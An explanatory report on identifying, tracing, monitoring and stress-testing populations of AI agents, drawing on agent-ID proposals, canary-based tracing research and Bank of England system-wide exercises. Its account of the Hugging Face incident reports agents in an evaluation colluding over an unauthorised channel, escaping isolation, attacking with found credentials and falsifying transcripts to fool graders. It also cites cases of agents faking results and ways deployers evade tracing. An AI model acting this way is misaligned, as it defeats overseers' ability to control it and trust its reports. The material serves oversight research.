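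Chan and colleagues point out that agents have no way to authenticate each other that yet compares with the login systems people use. Identity labels attached to an agent's output may also be lost, because others can remove them. An agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, which is hard to achieve without a widely trusted issuer.

Consumers' agents are even harder to identify. A shop has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent, and if the customer has shared a password with it, the shop may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. FIDO, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes this work as early-stage.

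A public or state register would list agents so that authorities, and perhaps anyone else, could look them up, much as vehicle registries connect number plates to owners. No country appears to require every agent to register. The EU AI Act provides for a database in which providers must register many high-risk AI systems, but each entry describes a product, not each of its running copies. A US intelligence official urged in August 2026 that agents carry digital IDs, which would not require a state register. Chan and colleagues raise the alternative of a trusted intermediary that holds the identity of the person or company behind an agent.

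Registering every agent instance would soon become unmanageable if one hospital marketplace added 12,000 a day. A register of responsible firms and agent versions would be far smaller, and the marketplace could keep the session records itself.

### Counting, sampling and excluding agents

The first benefit of IDs for ecosystem-level assurance is that they let someone count the agents. If 90 of the 200 IDs list the same model, the operator knows that one faulty update could reach 45% of the population and can cap that model's share of trade. But the count is of little use unless each ID can be traced to a verified firm. Otherwise one firm could register fifty agents under different names, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

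A complete list also makes random sampling possible. Suppose 20 of the 200 agents run a faulty version, and an auditor has a test that always reveals the fault. If the auditor tests 30 agents chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one faulty agent is

1 − C(180, 30)/C(200, 30) ≈ 97%.

Without a list of registered agents, an auditor would have to test whichever agents their owners volunteered, and those owners might be unusually careful. Even if the auditor had a list, the results would not apply to agents that were never registered.

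The operator can also exclude an agent by revoking its ID. The firm that owns the agent could return with a new ID the next day, so the operator must also be able to bar the firm.

An ID does not show that its holder is safe. Likewise, fraudulent websites can have valid HTTPS certificates, which confirm that a site controls its domain name. Certifications listed in an agent's ID add some evidence about that agent's own behaviour, but not about collusion or correlated failure. An ID may not even show that an agent is doing what its user wants. According to Biometric Update, Dominic Forrest of the identity verification company iProov warned at a 2026 industry conference that an agent can authenticate with a valid passkey although nobody has verified the user's specific intent.

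### Theft, privacy and the power of issuers

Checking only that a credential is valid does not stop an agent from using a stolen one. In 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation found working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used them to attack it. About 700 agents took part, according to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cited by Biometric Update. They were among roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but had set up an unauthorised channel, and they shared access information with one another.

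Better handling of tokens would prevent some thefts. *Back to the Future* reports that firms often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where any agent with read access can use them. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. DPoP makes a copied token useless without its key, but it does not help if an attacker takes control of the agent, because the agent then signs the attacker's requests.

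Protecting users' privacy makes agents harder to count. If a hospital's agent uses the same ID on three marketplaces, suppliers could combine its orders, work out that the hospital is running short of drip sets and raise their prices. A different ID on each marketplace would prevent this, but a regulator would then count one agent as three. An intermediary could keep a list linking the three IDs and show it only to the regulator. That list would be an obvious target for attackers, and Chan and colleagues warn that it is difficult to stop someone who has obtained a user's identity from passing it on.

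Whoever issues the IDs gains power over the market. An issuer could charge high fees, delay a competitor's application or cut off a firm for political reasons. It could also shut down the market by accident. If every token lasts an hour and the only issuer is offline for two, all 200 agents lose access, a correlated failure caused by the safety measure itself. Longer-lived tokens would reduce this risk but give thieves more time to use stolen ones. Having several issuers would limit each one's power and the effect of an outage, but careless firms would then go to whichever issuer checked least. The marketplace would need minimum standards for issuers and a right of appeal for firms that lose their IDs.

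Issuers of IDs gain power as more services refuse agents without one. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experimentation with IDs, mainly where agents can have a large effect, such as when they make payments or contact people. They think services should still admit agents without IDs, although a payment service could limit how often those agents make requests. Admitting them would protect people who run an agent on their own computer and have no company to vouch for it. Services could also encourage the use of IDs, for example by letting agents that present one skip the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. HTTPS spread in a similar way, without central enforcement, because browsers and search engines encouraged it.

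A marketplace for hospital supplies has good reason to be stricter, because its members are known firms that can obtain credentials and a bad order could leave patients without treatment. On ordinary websites, refusing all agents without credentials could give people a reason to pass their agents off as human. John Fiske, who chairs the Kantara group, considers agents that misrepresent themselves as human users one of the biggest risks. Agents that succeed in this would also be missing from any count of the population.

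## Tracing and monitoring agents in use

An agent with no ID, or a stolen one, still leaves evidence when it does harm, but several organisations usually hold different parts of it. Suppose an unidentified agent sends a glove supplier thousands of price requests an hour and slows its website. The supplier has a log of the requests and the network addresses they came from. The model vendor, the company that hosts the agent's language model, has records of the session and the account behind it. But the vendor handles a vast number of sessions at once and cannot see what the agent does with the model's answers. The deployer knows what the agent was for, perhaps a daily price check, but may not know that anything has gone wrong.

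### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 illustrates this split. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised channel sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. The researchers believe that a single agent of similar ability could not have achieved as much, even if it had run for a very long time.

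OpenAI had early warnings. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and that agents had gained internet access they were not supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic caused an internal service to fail, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service and took it offline. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see how significant the messages between agents were. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

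Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems with software that uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine security alerts. It then had AI agents analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, could therefore describe which systems the attackers had reached, and it concluded that autonomous agents had carried out the attack. But Hugging Face did not know which model the attacking agents ran on, or whether a vendor hosted it.

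The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, though it still had no sign of a connection to the breach. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI had linked to its agents. These matches connected the two investigations, nine days after the intrusion began.

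Attribution should have been unusually easy here because OpenAI had built the model, hosted it and deployed the agents. It therefore held the session records and knew the purpose. Most deployers rent their model from a vendor, which splits that knowledge between two companies. The records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined. The agents made these small changes to fool the software they thought would score their work, but the changes could also have misled an investigator. It is safer to compare a transcript with records the agent cannot edit, such as those of the service it contacted.

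### Marking what an agent reads

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find the right session without relying on a lucky match. In the glove example, the supplier would report the unknown agent to an authority whose requests vendors have agreed to answer, such as the police or the marketplace's abuse team. The authority places a distinctive marker, called a *canary*, in something the agent is about to read. The canary could be a made-up product code on a page the agent visits every hour. The authority notes when the agent reads the page, then sends the code and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.

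Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window. If one contains the code, the vendor looks up the account. It can then warn the deployer, slow or suspend the agent, or hand over the account details through a legal process. Because the vendor runs the search itself, the authority never sees other customers' sessions.

A made-up code works well if the deployer is not trying to hide. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they put into conversations and every one they planted in server responses during hacking exercises, when nothing filtered the agent's input. Web agents often strip pages down before the model reads them. When another language model did the stripping, the most robust codes still got through more than 60% of the time.

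To avoid detection, a deployer can destroy the code by having software reword everything before it reaches the vendor. For such cases, the authority marks the content with general properties, such as an angry tone, a certain topic and a habit of asking questions. Each property is common, so only a combination can identify the session. The authority secretly draws *k* properties from a longer list, and the vendor reports any session in which its software detects at least *m* of them.

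| Type of agent | Properties needed, out of five | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewording | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversing with people | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewording, the deployer knows the whole list and replaces every property on it. This defeated most traces of conversations, though marking nine properties instead of five raised the share found to 84.7%. A deployer who also knows the matching rule could discard every input that contains too many listed properties. In the tests, this would also have discarded 84% of unmarked conversations and 46% of unmarked web pages, because many ordinary inputs contain those properties too.

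These are laboratory results. The conversations were synthetic, and the false-match rate for hacking exercises comes from only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

The false matches matter more than their percentages suggest. If 10,000 other conversations are active in the time window, a rate of 1.5% produces 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. Requiring six properties out of nine cuts the rate to 0.2%, or 20 wrong matches, but finds only 79% of marked conversations. The authority could instead repeat the five-property test three times with fresh properties. If the rounds were independent, the expected number of innocent conversations that matched every time would be

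10,000 × 0.015³ ≈ 0.03,

while the right one would match all three times with a probability of 0.964³, or about 90%. The rounds are unlikely to be fully independent, because a customer who writes angrily about late deliveries in one message will probably do so in the next. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a list of candidates, which the vendor's abuse team or a legal process should review before anyone acts on it.

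Even a correct match shows only that a session on a particular account received the marked content at a particular time. The account might belong to a software firm that runs agents for forty hospitals, or to someone whose login a criminal has stolen. The vendor also cannot tell from its own logs whether the agent later caused the harm.

The method needs an honest vendor that keeps session logs, and an authority that can place marked content where the agent will encounter it. If an agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to guess where it will go next. A wrong guess produces no match and wastes time, but incriminates no one. At Hugging Face, the method could have helped only if OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions. The method does not work when a deployer runs the model on its own machines, because no vendor has a log to search.

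### What to measure across a population

Tracing assumes that somebody's agent is responsible. But if a hundred hospitals' agents all turn to the same supplier at once, each may have behaved reasonably, and finding their owners explains little. Someone has to monitor the whole population to notice such a pattern.

| Measure | What it would help to judge | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of active agents | Whether the population is outgrowing its safeguards | Marketplaces that register agents; vendors, which can count sessions |
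| Share of agents on one model | How many could fail together | Each vendor for its own customers; deployers |
| Volume of trade between firms' agents | Which firms a failure could reach | Marketplaces and payment networks |
| Incidents per million interactions | Whether dealings between agents are getting safer | Affected firms for the incidents; marketplaces for the interactions |

Each organisation that could collect data on agents would miss something. A vendor can count sessions but may not know which firms an agent deals with. A cloud company knows how much computing power a customer rents, but often little about what the customer does with it. Payment networks see completed purchases but not the negotiations that led to them. Mastercard's Australian service can recognise purchases made by an agent. A regulator could combine these sources if it had the legal power to demand the data,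 though usually only from firms it supervises.

The share of agents on each model gives a simple measure of how alike the population is. If the shares are s₁, s₂ and so on, the probability that two agents picked at random run the same model is

s₁² + s₂² + … .

If three models run 45%, 35% and 20% of the agents, the chance that two agents picked at random run on the same model is 36.5%. A marketplace could weight the shares by trading volume, since an agent that places a thousand orders a day can do more damage than one that places ten.

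Incident rates are harder to use because serious incidents should be rare. The hospital marketplace aims for at most two seriously failed orders a year. If the true average is two, about one year in seven would still have four or more by chance, so four failures would be weak evidence that the agents had become more dangerous. Near misses, such as orders that a person stopped in time, are more informative if they are more common. A rise from 100 to 200 a year would be very unlikely to happen by chance, although firms might have become better at reporting near misses.

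British regulators already monitor some outcomes on a large scale. The Financial Conduct Authority receives about a billion rows of market data a day, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026), and plans to use an AI agent to supervise around 9,000 small firms that report their transactions. The Competition and Markets Authority scans public tenders for signs of bid-rigging. Such tools could reveal that sellers' prices move together, whether people or agents set them, but not that the sellers' agents share a model, which the regulator would need to know to fix the problem.

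### What the 2026 survey shows regulators

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey that the Bank ran with the FCA. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. The detailed findings come from 105 firms that completed the full survey. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2%, about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy.

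Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that another 14% planned to deploy agents within a year. Even including planned uses, fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. On these figures, British finance does not yet have large populations of independent trading agents.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as autonomy. A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, found that 93% of financial firms with agents gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The two surveys covered different firms, but the large gap between their results suggests that their questions also differed. An agent that answers routine emails without approval might count as autonomous in one survey and as limited in the other.

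Participation in the British survey is voluntary, as Burges Salmon (2026) notes, so the results describe only the firms that took part. Ten of those firms accounted for 43% of the AI systems reported. The survey runs only every two years, while vendors replace their models every few months.

Its figures on suppliers are the most useful for judging correlated failure. Of the relationships firms reported with each type of supplier, the three largest cloud providers accounted for 79% and the three largest suppliers of model access for 54%. These shares do not measure how many agents would fail if one model did, and the firms may not know either. For their most important systems from outside suppliers, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms. In the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of this Bank of England forum said that firms have limited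 control over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. They also warned that failures could spread within and between firms even where the underlying models differ.

The Bank of England wants to know more about how agents react to one another. Earlier in 2026, it says, its Financial Policy Committee asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the committee warned that autonomous AI could amplify market swings and shortages of cash, and considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information. A survey in which each firm describes its own systems cannot capture such reactions, so regulators would need records from several firms covering the same few minutes.

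### Reporting an incident with several causes

Incident reports could provide some of those records. Legal 500 reports that the FCA will extend its existing rules on major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. Suppliers designated under the UK's critical third parties regime must also report major incidents. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Each duty falls on a single firm, and none appears to provide for a joint report when agents from several firms cause harm together.

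British regulators say a deployer remains responsible for what its agent does, however autonomous the agent is. That helps when one agent is at fault, but less when the problem arises from how agents interact. If a hospital's agent misreads an ambiguous offer from a supplier's agent, both organisations might report the bad order, and a regulator could count it as two incidents. Alternatively, each might blame the other and report nothing. If several sellers' agents gradually raise their prices together, no seller has an individual failure that it could report.

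In the Hugging Face incident, the two companies found each other because both had the same credentials, server name and storage account in their records. If firms listed such identifiers in their reports in a standard form, a regulator could automatically match reports of the same event. To protect secrets, firms could submit scrambled versions that match only when the originals do. This would be safe for long random strings, such as the passwords that programs use, but someone could guess a server name, scramble it in the same way and check whether it appears in the reports.

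Legal duties also miss much of what happens inside AI companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst. The inquiry at OpenAI was a step in that direction, although OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings.

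### Secrecy and the number of alerts

Firms have reasons to resist both tracing and monitoring. A vendor that keeps every session long enough to search it also holds its customers' price limits and negotiating tactics. An authority could also use the tracing method to identify people who have done nothing wrong, such as a journalist whose agent was collecting public documents. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept tracing requests only from authorised bodies, limit the number of requests and keep a record for auditors. These safeguards depend on someone outside the vendor checking that record.

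Population measures use data that is less sensitive. A regulator can calculate each model's share of trade from totals, without reading any negotiations. It needs the negotiation records only after something has gone wrong, and firms may have deleted them by then unless the rules set a minimum period for keeping logs.

Too many alerts may be a greater obstacle than too little data. If software checked each of the marketplace's 6,000 daily negotiations and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise 60 false alarms a day, or about 22,000 a year. Staff would have to find perhaps two seriously failed orders among that year's alarms. Reviewing the alarms at ten minutes each would take ten hours a day. A market with a thousand times as many negotiations would produce 60,000 false alarms a day at the same error rate.

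Reid and colleagues warn that oversight of multi-agent systems can become overloaded before people can intervene. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants from banks and insurers suggested relying more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. For the marketplace, this could mean raising a single alarm when twenty hospitals' agents turn to the same supplier within an hour, and automatically slowing orders until someone has checked them.

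At OpenAI, responders investigated the June alert, understood much of what was happening and let the evaluation continue, so fewer alarms would not have been enough. A monitoring scheme also needs rules, set in advance, for who may stop the agents and what evidence is sufficient to stop them.

AI can help with the volume, as it did at Hugging Face, but it may be unavailable when defenders need it. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company then used GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

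### Agents outside any scheme

Attackers can use the same freedom that helped Hugging Face. If a deployer downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, no vendor can search the agent's sessions, suspend the deployer's account or count the agent. If the deployer rented the same model from a hosting company, the host could keep logs and suspend the account.

Chocron and colleagues argue that tracing would still cover many dangerous agents, because even malicious deployers want the most capable models and an easy way to use them. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code in a spying campaign against about thirty targets. But a modest model is enough for some purposes. In their own experiments, an agent running on Qwen 3.5-9B, an open-weight model that fits on a single graphics card, solved 46% of a set of web-hacking challenges. Effective tracing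 would also give malicious deployers a new reason to leave hosted models, so it may cover a smaller share of agents once everyone knows about it than it would today.

A service can partly protect itself without knowing where an agent comes from. The hospital marketplace could let unidentified agents see prices and place small orders, but require a deposit or a person's confirmation for anything larger. Since one attacker can pose as many agents, a supplier would also need a combined limit on orders from unidentified agents. If the limit were 5% of a stock of 12,000 boxes of gloves, these agents could take at most 600 boxes, however many of them there were.

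Under that limit, honest newcomers could find that a stranger has already used up the allowance. Because agents can pose as human, the service must also apply the limit to anyone who cannot prove that they are a person or a known agent. A public website would therefore have to slow down many ordinary visitors.

Treating unfamiliar agents more cautiously also does little against an agent that uses someone else's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Services therefore need to limit how much a recognised account can do in a short time, particularly when its activity starts to differ from its owner's usual behaviour.

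## How financial regulators stress-test a whole system

Monitoring can detect that twenty hospitals' agents are rushing to one supplier, but only once the rush has begun. Financial regulators try to anticipate such reactions. In an ordinary stress test, a firm estimates how a severe hypothetical event would affect it. In a system-wide stress test, regulators put many institutions through the same hypothetical event and study how their reactions affect one another.

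### One institution or all of them

Microprudential supervision tries to keep each bank or insurer sound, while macroprudential supervision tries to keep the financial system working as a whole. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority supervises individual banks and insurers, and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the system.

A stress test can aim to protect the whole financial system and still miss how institutions interact. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) describes a test of whether banks could absorb losses and keep lending through deep recessions, large falls in asset prices and higher interest rates. In the final report on its first system-wide exercise, the Bank of England (2024) acknowledges that conventional tests usually cover one sector and do not capture how that sector interacts with the rest of the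 system.

Ten identical funds can illustrate the gap. Each holds assets of 100 and owes 80, so its equity, the part it owns outright, is 20. To limit its borrowing, each fund keeps its assets at five times its equity. If prices fall by 5%, each fund has assets of 95 and equity of 15. To bring its assets back to five times its equity, or 75, it sells 20 of assets and uses the money to repay debt.

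Together the funds sell 200. If every 100 sold lowers the price by 1%, the price falls by a further 2%. Each fund loses another 1.5, which leaves equity of 13.5 and room for assets of only 67.5, so it must sell 6 more. Ignoring losses on the sales themselves, the process continues like this:

| Step | Price fall | Each fund's equity afterwards | Each fund then sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial shock | 5% | 15 | 20 |
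| After the first sales | 2% | 13.5 | 6 |
| After the second sales | 0.6% | 13.1 | 1.6 |
| After the third sales | 0.16% | 13.0 | 0.4 |

The total fall is about 7.7%, roughly one and a half times the initial shock. The extra damage is a second-round effect, meaning harm caused by participants' reactions to a shock.

A supervisor who tested one fund against a 5% fall would find that it had equity of 15 and had followed a sensible rule. The test would give the same result if the market contained thirty such funds, but thirty funds would begin by selling 600, and the price would end up about 20% below its starting level. *The SWES* (Foulger, 2024), a Bank of England speech, describes the same problem in real markets, where behaviour that is rational for each participant can combine to create risk.

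Reverse stress testing starts from a failure and searches for events that could cause it. Suppose failure means that a fund loses half its equity. For one fund alone, prices would have to fall by 10%. If all ten funds follow the rule, an initial fall of about 7.6% is enough, because their own sales push prices down further. British rules require banks to run reverse stress tests on their own business, but a bank that leaves out other firms' reactions will overestimate the shock it can survive.

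### Participants and shock in the first exercise

Something close to the fund example happened in Britain in September 2022. Many pension schemes had put money into liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to hold more government bonds (gilts). When gilt prices dropped, the funds sold gilts to cut their borrowing, which pushed prices down further. LDI funds and pension schemes sold about £38 billion of gilts in three weeks, and the Bank of England had to buy gilts itself.

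The Bank of England launched its first system-wide exploratory scenario in June 2023 and describes it as the first exercise of its kind in the world. Central banks had mostly used models to study system-wide dynamics, but models struggle to capture how firms behave under stress, so the Bank asked the firms themselves what they would do.

About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and central counterparties, which stand between the two sides of a trade and guarantee it. They accounted for over 60% of gilt trading in 2023 and more than 90% of the market for LDI funds that borrow. The Bank also consulted around 20 other firms, such as rating agencies and pension consultants.

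In the scenario, geopolitical tensions set off a market shock that lasts ten business days. Gilt prices fall, pushing yields up by 1.15 percentage points. The extra interest that sound companies pay, compared with the government, to borrow in sterling rises by 1.3 percentage points, and a medium-sized hedge fund defaults. The Bank supplied a day-by-day account of events and figures for about 40 market variables, and every firm started from its actual positions on 31 October 2023.

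### Two rounds of answers

In the first round, funds, insurers and pension schemes modelled the effect on their business for each day and explained what they would do. Banks said how much they would lend to these clients and how many bonds they would buy from them. All participants estimated how much margin (collateral that covers losses on a trade) they would pay or receive. The Bank compared the answers, scaled them up to whole markets and checked them against its own model.

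The combined answers pointed to heavy sales of corporate bonds and a shortage of credit, so the Bank made the scenario worse for the second round. It raised companies' borrowing costs further and made loans and hedging harder to get. It also told participants where they had misjudged one another and asked whether they would now act differently. This let each firm take the others' reactions into account, which a single round would not have done. Most banks then said they would hold at least 20% fewer corporate bonds than they had first planned.

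The most important misjudgement concerned repo, a short-term loan secured on bonds. More than half of the fund managers saw extra repo as a way to meet at least some urgent needs, but over a third of these managers had at least one fund that no participating bank would have lent more to. The banks had the money but were worried about which clients might default. Each bank's caution was reasonable by itself, as the funds' rule was in the example.

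Firms also overestimated how much more initial margin, a deposit against possible future losses, central counterparties would require as markets became more volatile. Among firms that deal with the counterparties directly, the median estimate was nine times the counterparties' own. Overestimating is the safer error, but the Bank of England warns that the same method, which relies on recent crises, could produce estimates that are too low in a different kind of crisis.

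### Gilts held up and corporate bonds did not

Margin calls on funds, insurers and pension schemes came to about £94 billion. These institutions met most of their needs by pledging assets, which avoided a rush of sales at the start. But many then tried to rebuild their reserves before the crisis was over. LDI funds asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion. To raise it, the schemes sold assets or withdrew money from other funds, some of which then had to sell corporate bonds.

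The gilt market coped with sales of about £4.7 billion by funds and pension schemes, far less than in 2022. Banks were the main buyers, and the sales used up 70% of what banks were willing to hold before demanding better terms. If hedging had become much harder, the figure would have been 130%.

In the corporate bond market, firms wanted to sell about £7.5 billion of bonds, but banks were willing to hold only about £4 billion, and other buyers would have arrived slowly. The Bank concluded that this market could suddenly become illiquid, with sellers finding buyers only at much lower prices. The firms' reactions therefore deepened the shock, but the Bank did not find that the lower prices would force significant further sales, which is what happens in the fund example.

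These results depended heavily on the starting date. In October 2023 hedge funds lent more than they borrowed in the gilt repo market, but by November 2024 they were net borrowers of around £50 billion. The Bank estimated that a similar shock in October 2024, combined with a 10% cut in banks' repo lending to hedge funds, could have caused as much as £5 billion of additional gilt sales. That would have more than doubled the total and used up the rest of the banks' willingness to buy.

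Changes have followed slowly. The final report cited a new facility through which the Bank could lend directly to eligible funds, insurers and pension schemes if the gilt market stopped working. The Pensions Regulator planned to explore better data on what pension schemes would sell in a crisis. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), the Bank was still exploring how to make the repo market more resilient.

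### A second exercise on private markets

In December 2025 the Bank of England launched a second exercise, on private equity funds, which buy companies, and private credit funds, which lend to them. These funds have grown from $3 trillion to around $11 trillion worldwide in a decade. Companies owned by private equity employ more than two million people in Britain. The Bank says that nobody knows much about how the sector, at its present size, would fare in a long downturn.

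The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) sets out a global recession lasting five years. British output shrinks by 4%, unemployment peaks at 7.5%, share prices fall by 35%, and the Bank's interest rate reaches 7%. The longer period suits loans and companies that are rarely sold and only occasionally valued by funds. After the first round, the 46 participants receive combined results and may revise their answers.

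The first round was in its final stages in October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg article. The Bank of England planned to share interim findings later that year and publish its final report in 2027.

This scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies, so it treats AI as an investment and not as a market participant. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that turmoil caused by AI was among the options for the next system-wide exercise, but that the Bank had not made a decision. Officials are concerned about herding, in which many trading agents make the same move at once and amplify a shock.

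### Frontier AI in the 2027 operational test

The Bank of England already has firmer plans to include AI in a different kind of test, the *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, which examines what happens when services stop working. In the 2022 test, firms had to deal with corrupted data in a retail payment system. The 2024 test covered services that financial firms provide to one another, and the 2026 test covers the failure of a cloud provider, with findings due in summer 2027. Authorities in other countries also run cyber stress tests (Baudino, 2026, *Cyber risk stress testing by authorities for the banking sector*).

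The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that recent incidents show how hard it is to control individual AI agents and how several of them interact. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) says the report also confirmed that the 2027 operational test will include a frontier AI scenario. The test will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services.

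As Business Quarter describes it, the scenario is mainly about sophisticated cyberattacks and the outages they cause. It could show whether several banks would wait for the same overstretched supplier to repair their systems, but not what happens when the banks' own agents trade with one another. A separate exercise planned for December was to test how the authorities would coordinate during several AI incidents at once.

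### What the regulators rely on

The Bank's two system-wide exercises show what such a test requires, and how much harder it becomes outside regulated markets.

| Requirement | First exercise | Private markets exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers or strong persuasion | The regulators that backed it supervise many of the participants | Participation is voluntary |
| Known participants | About 50 firms with a large share of gilt trading | 46 firms, whose private credit managers cover around half of such lending to companies |
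| Balance-sheet data | Actual positions on one date | Large gaps, which the Bank tried to fill before designing the scenario |
| A common measure of loss | Mostly prices in markets that trade every day | Occasional valuations that involve judgement |
| Tools to act on the result | Emergency lending, and rules for regulated firms | Mainly rules for the banks and insurers that finance the funds |

The Bank of England does not regulate private equity or investment funds and cannot compel them to take part, according to PE Insights' *BoE targets resilience of $16tn private markets with first-ever sector-wide stress test*, but it persuaded large firms such as Blackstone and Apollo to join. The firms risk little, because the Bank does not test the resilience of any single firm and promises to publish nothing about individual participants. They also learn how their lenders and investors would behave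 in a crisis, which they cannot find out alone.

Regulators need tools to fix the weaknesses they find. After the 2022 crisis, the Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds hold enough collateral to withstand a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points. The regulators put this into effect, which is one reason the gilt market held up in the exercise. Money market funds had also built up larger reserves, but no rule required them to keep these, and the Bank feared that the funds would let them shrink as memories of the crisis faded.

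### Familiar scenarios, gaming and false comfort

Critics object that stress tests prepare firms for the previous crisis. In the Bank's scenario, gilt yields rose slightly less than they did in 2022, and companies' borrowing costs rose about as much as in March 2020. Firms had strengthened their defences after both episodes. The central counterparties' models already included them, so initial margin rose by less than 5%, compared with 40% worldwide in early 2020. A more unusual shock might have produced larger margin calls.

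In February 2023 the US Federal Reserve published a stress test whose main scenario assumed falling interest rates. A month later Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet part of the test, but a supervisor who relied on the main scenario would have missed the risk from rising rates.

Regulators can reply that their tests go beyond repeating old crises. The Bank, for example, combined two past shocks into a scenario that covered more markets than either. Reverse stress testing also helps because it doesn't start from a chosen event, but it can find only the routes to failure that someone has included in the model.

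Firms may also game a test. A bank that knows the reference date can reduce its risks shortly beforehand, and any firm can claim that it would react more calmly than it really would. System-wide tests offer some protection, because the regulator can compare answers from both sides of a relationship. The Bank learned from the banks that the funds were too optimistic about repo. It could not check the banks' own promises to buy bonds in this way, and it warned that their managers might be more cautious in a real crisis.

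If firms face no penalty for a bad result, they have less reason to give flattering answers, but perhaps also less reason to improve. The European Central Bank's 2024 cyber test did not change how much capital banks had to hold. *数字风险监管* ("Supervising digital risk"), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, studies that test and finds that closer scrutiny by supervisors can still correct underinvestment in cyber resilience.

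A good result can also reassure people too much. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European Banking Authority's stress test in July 2011, and governments had to rescue it that October. The test had measured its capital, but Dexia ran out of funding. Regulators can reduce this danger by publishing how close a market came to failing. Reporting that gilt sales took up 70% of what the banks were willing to buy, and could have taken up 130%, is much more informative than reporting a pass.

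But such figures go out of date. The first exercise took 17 months from launch to final report, and hedge funds had reversed their position in the repo market by the end. The Bank therefore plans to update its findings between full exercises, using its own models and regular discussions with firms. This should be quicker, but it brings back some of the reliance on models that the Bank had tried to reduce by asking firms directly.

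## Stress-testing populations of AI agents

In the Bank of England's system-wide exercises, firms had to predict how they would react to a crisis. A tester of AI agents could instead run the agents and record what they do, and could repeat the same crisis hundreds of times, which no regulator could ask of fund managers. No authority appears to have done this yet with agents from several firms. The evidence so far comes from laboratory experiments and theoretical models, most of them about financial markets.

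### Testing a marketplace for panic buying

Suppose the operator of the hospital marketplace wants to know whether a shortage would set off panic buying. It first decides whether to test all 200 agents or a sample with the same mix of models and roles. The software firms supply working copies of these agents with the instructions, tools and spending limits used in real trading, because a stand-in built from a description might react differently. The operator then builds a sealed copy of the marketplace, with realistic stocks, prices and delivery times but no real money or goods.

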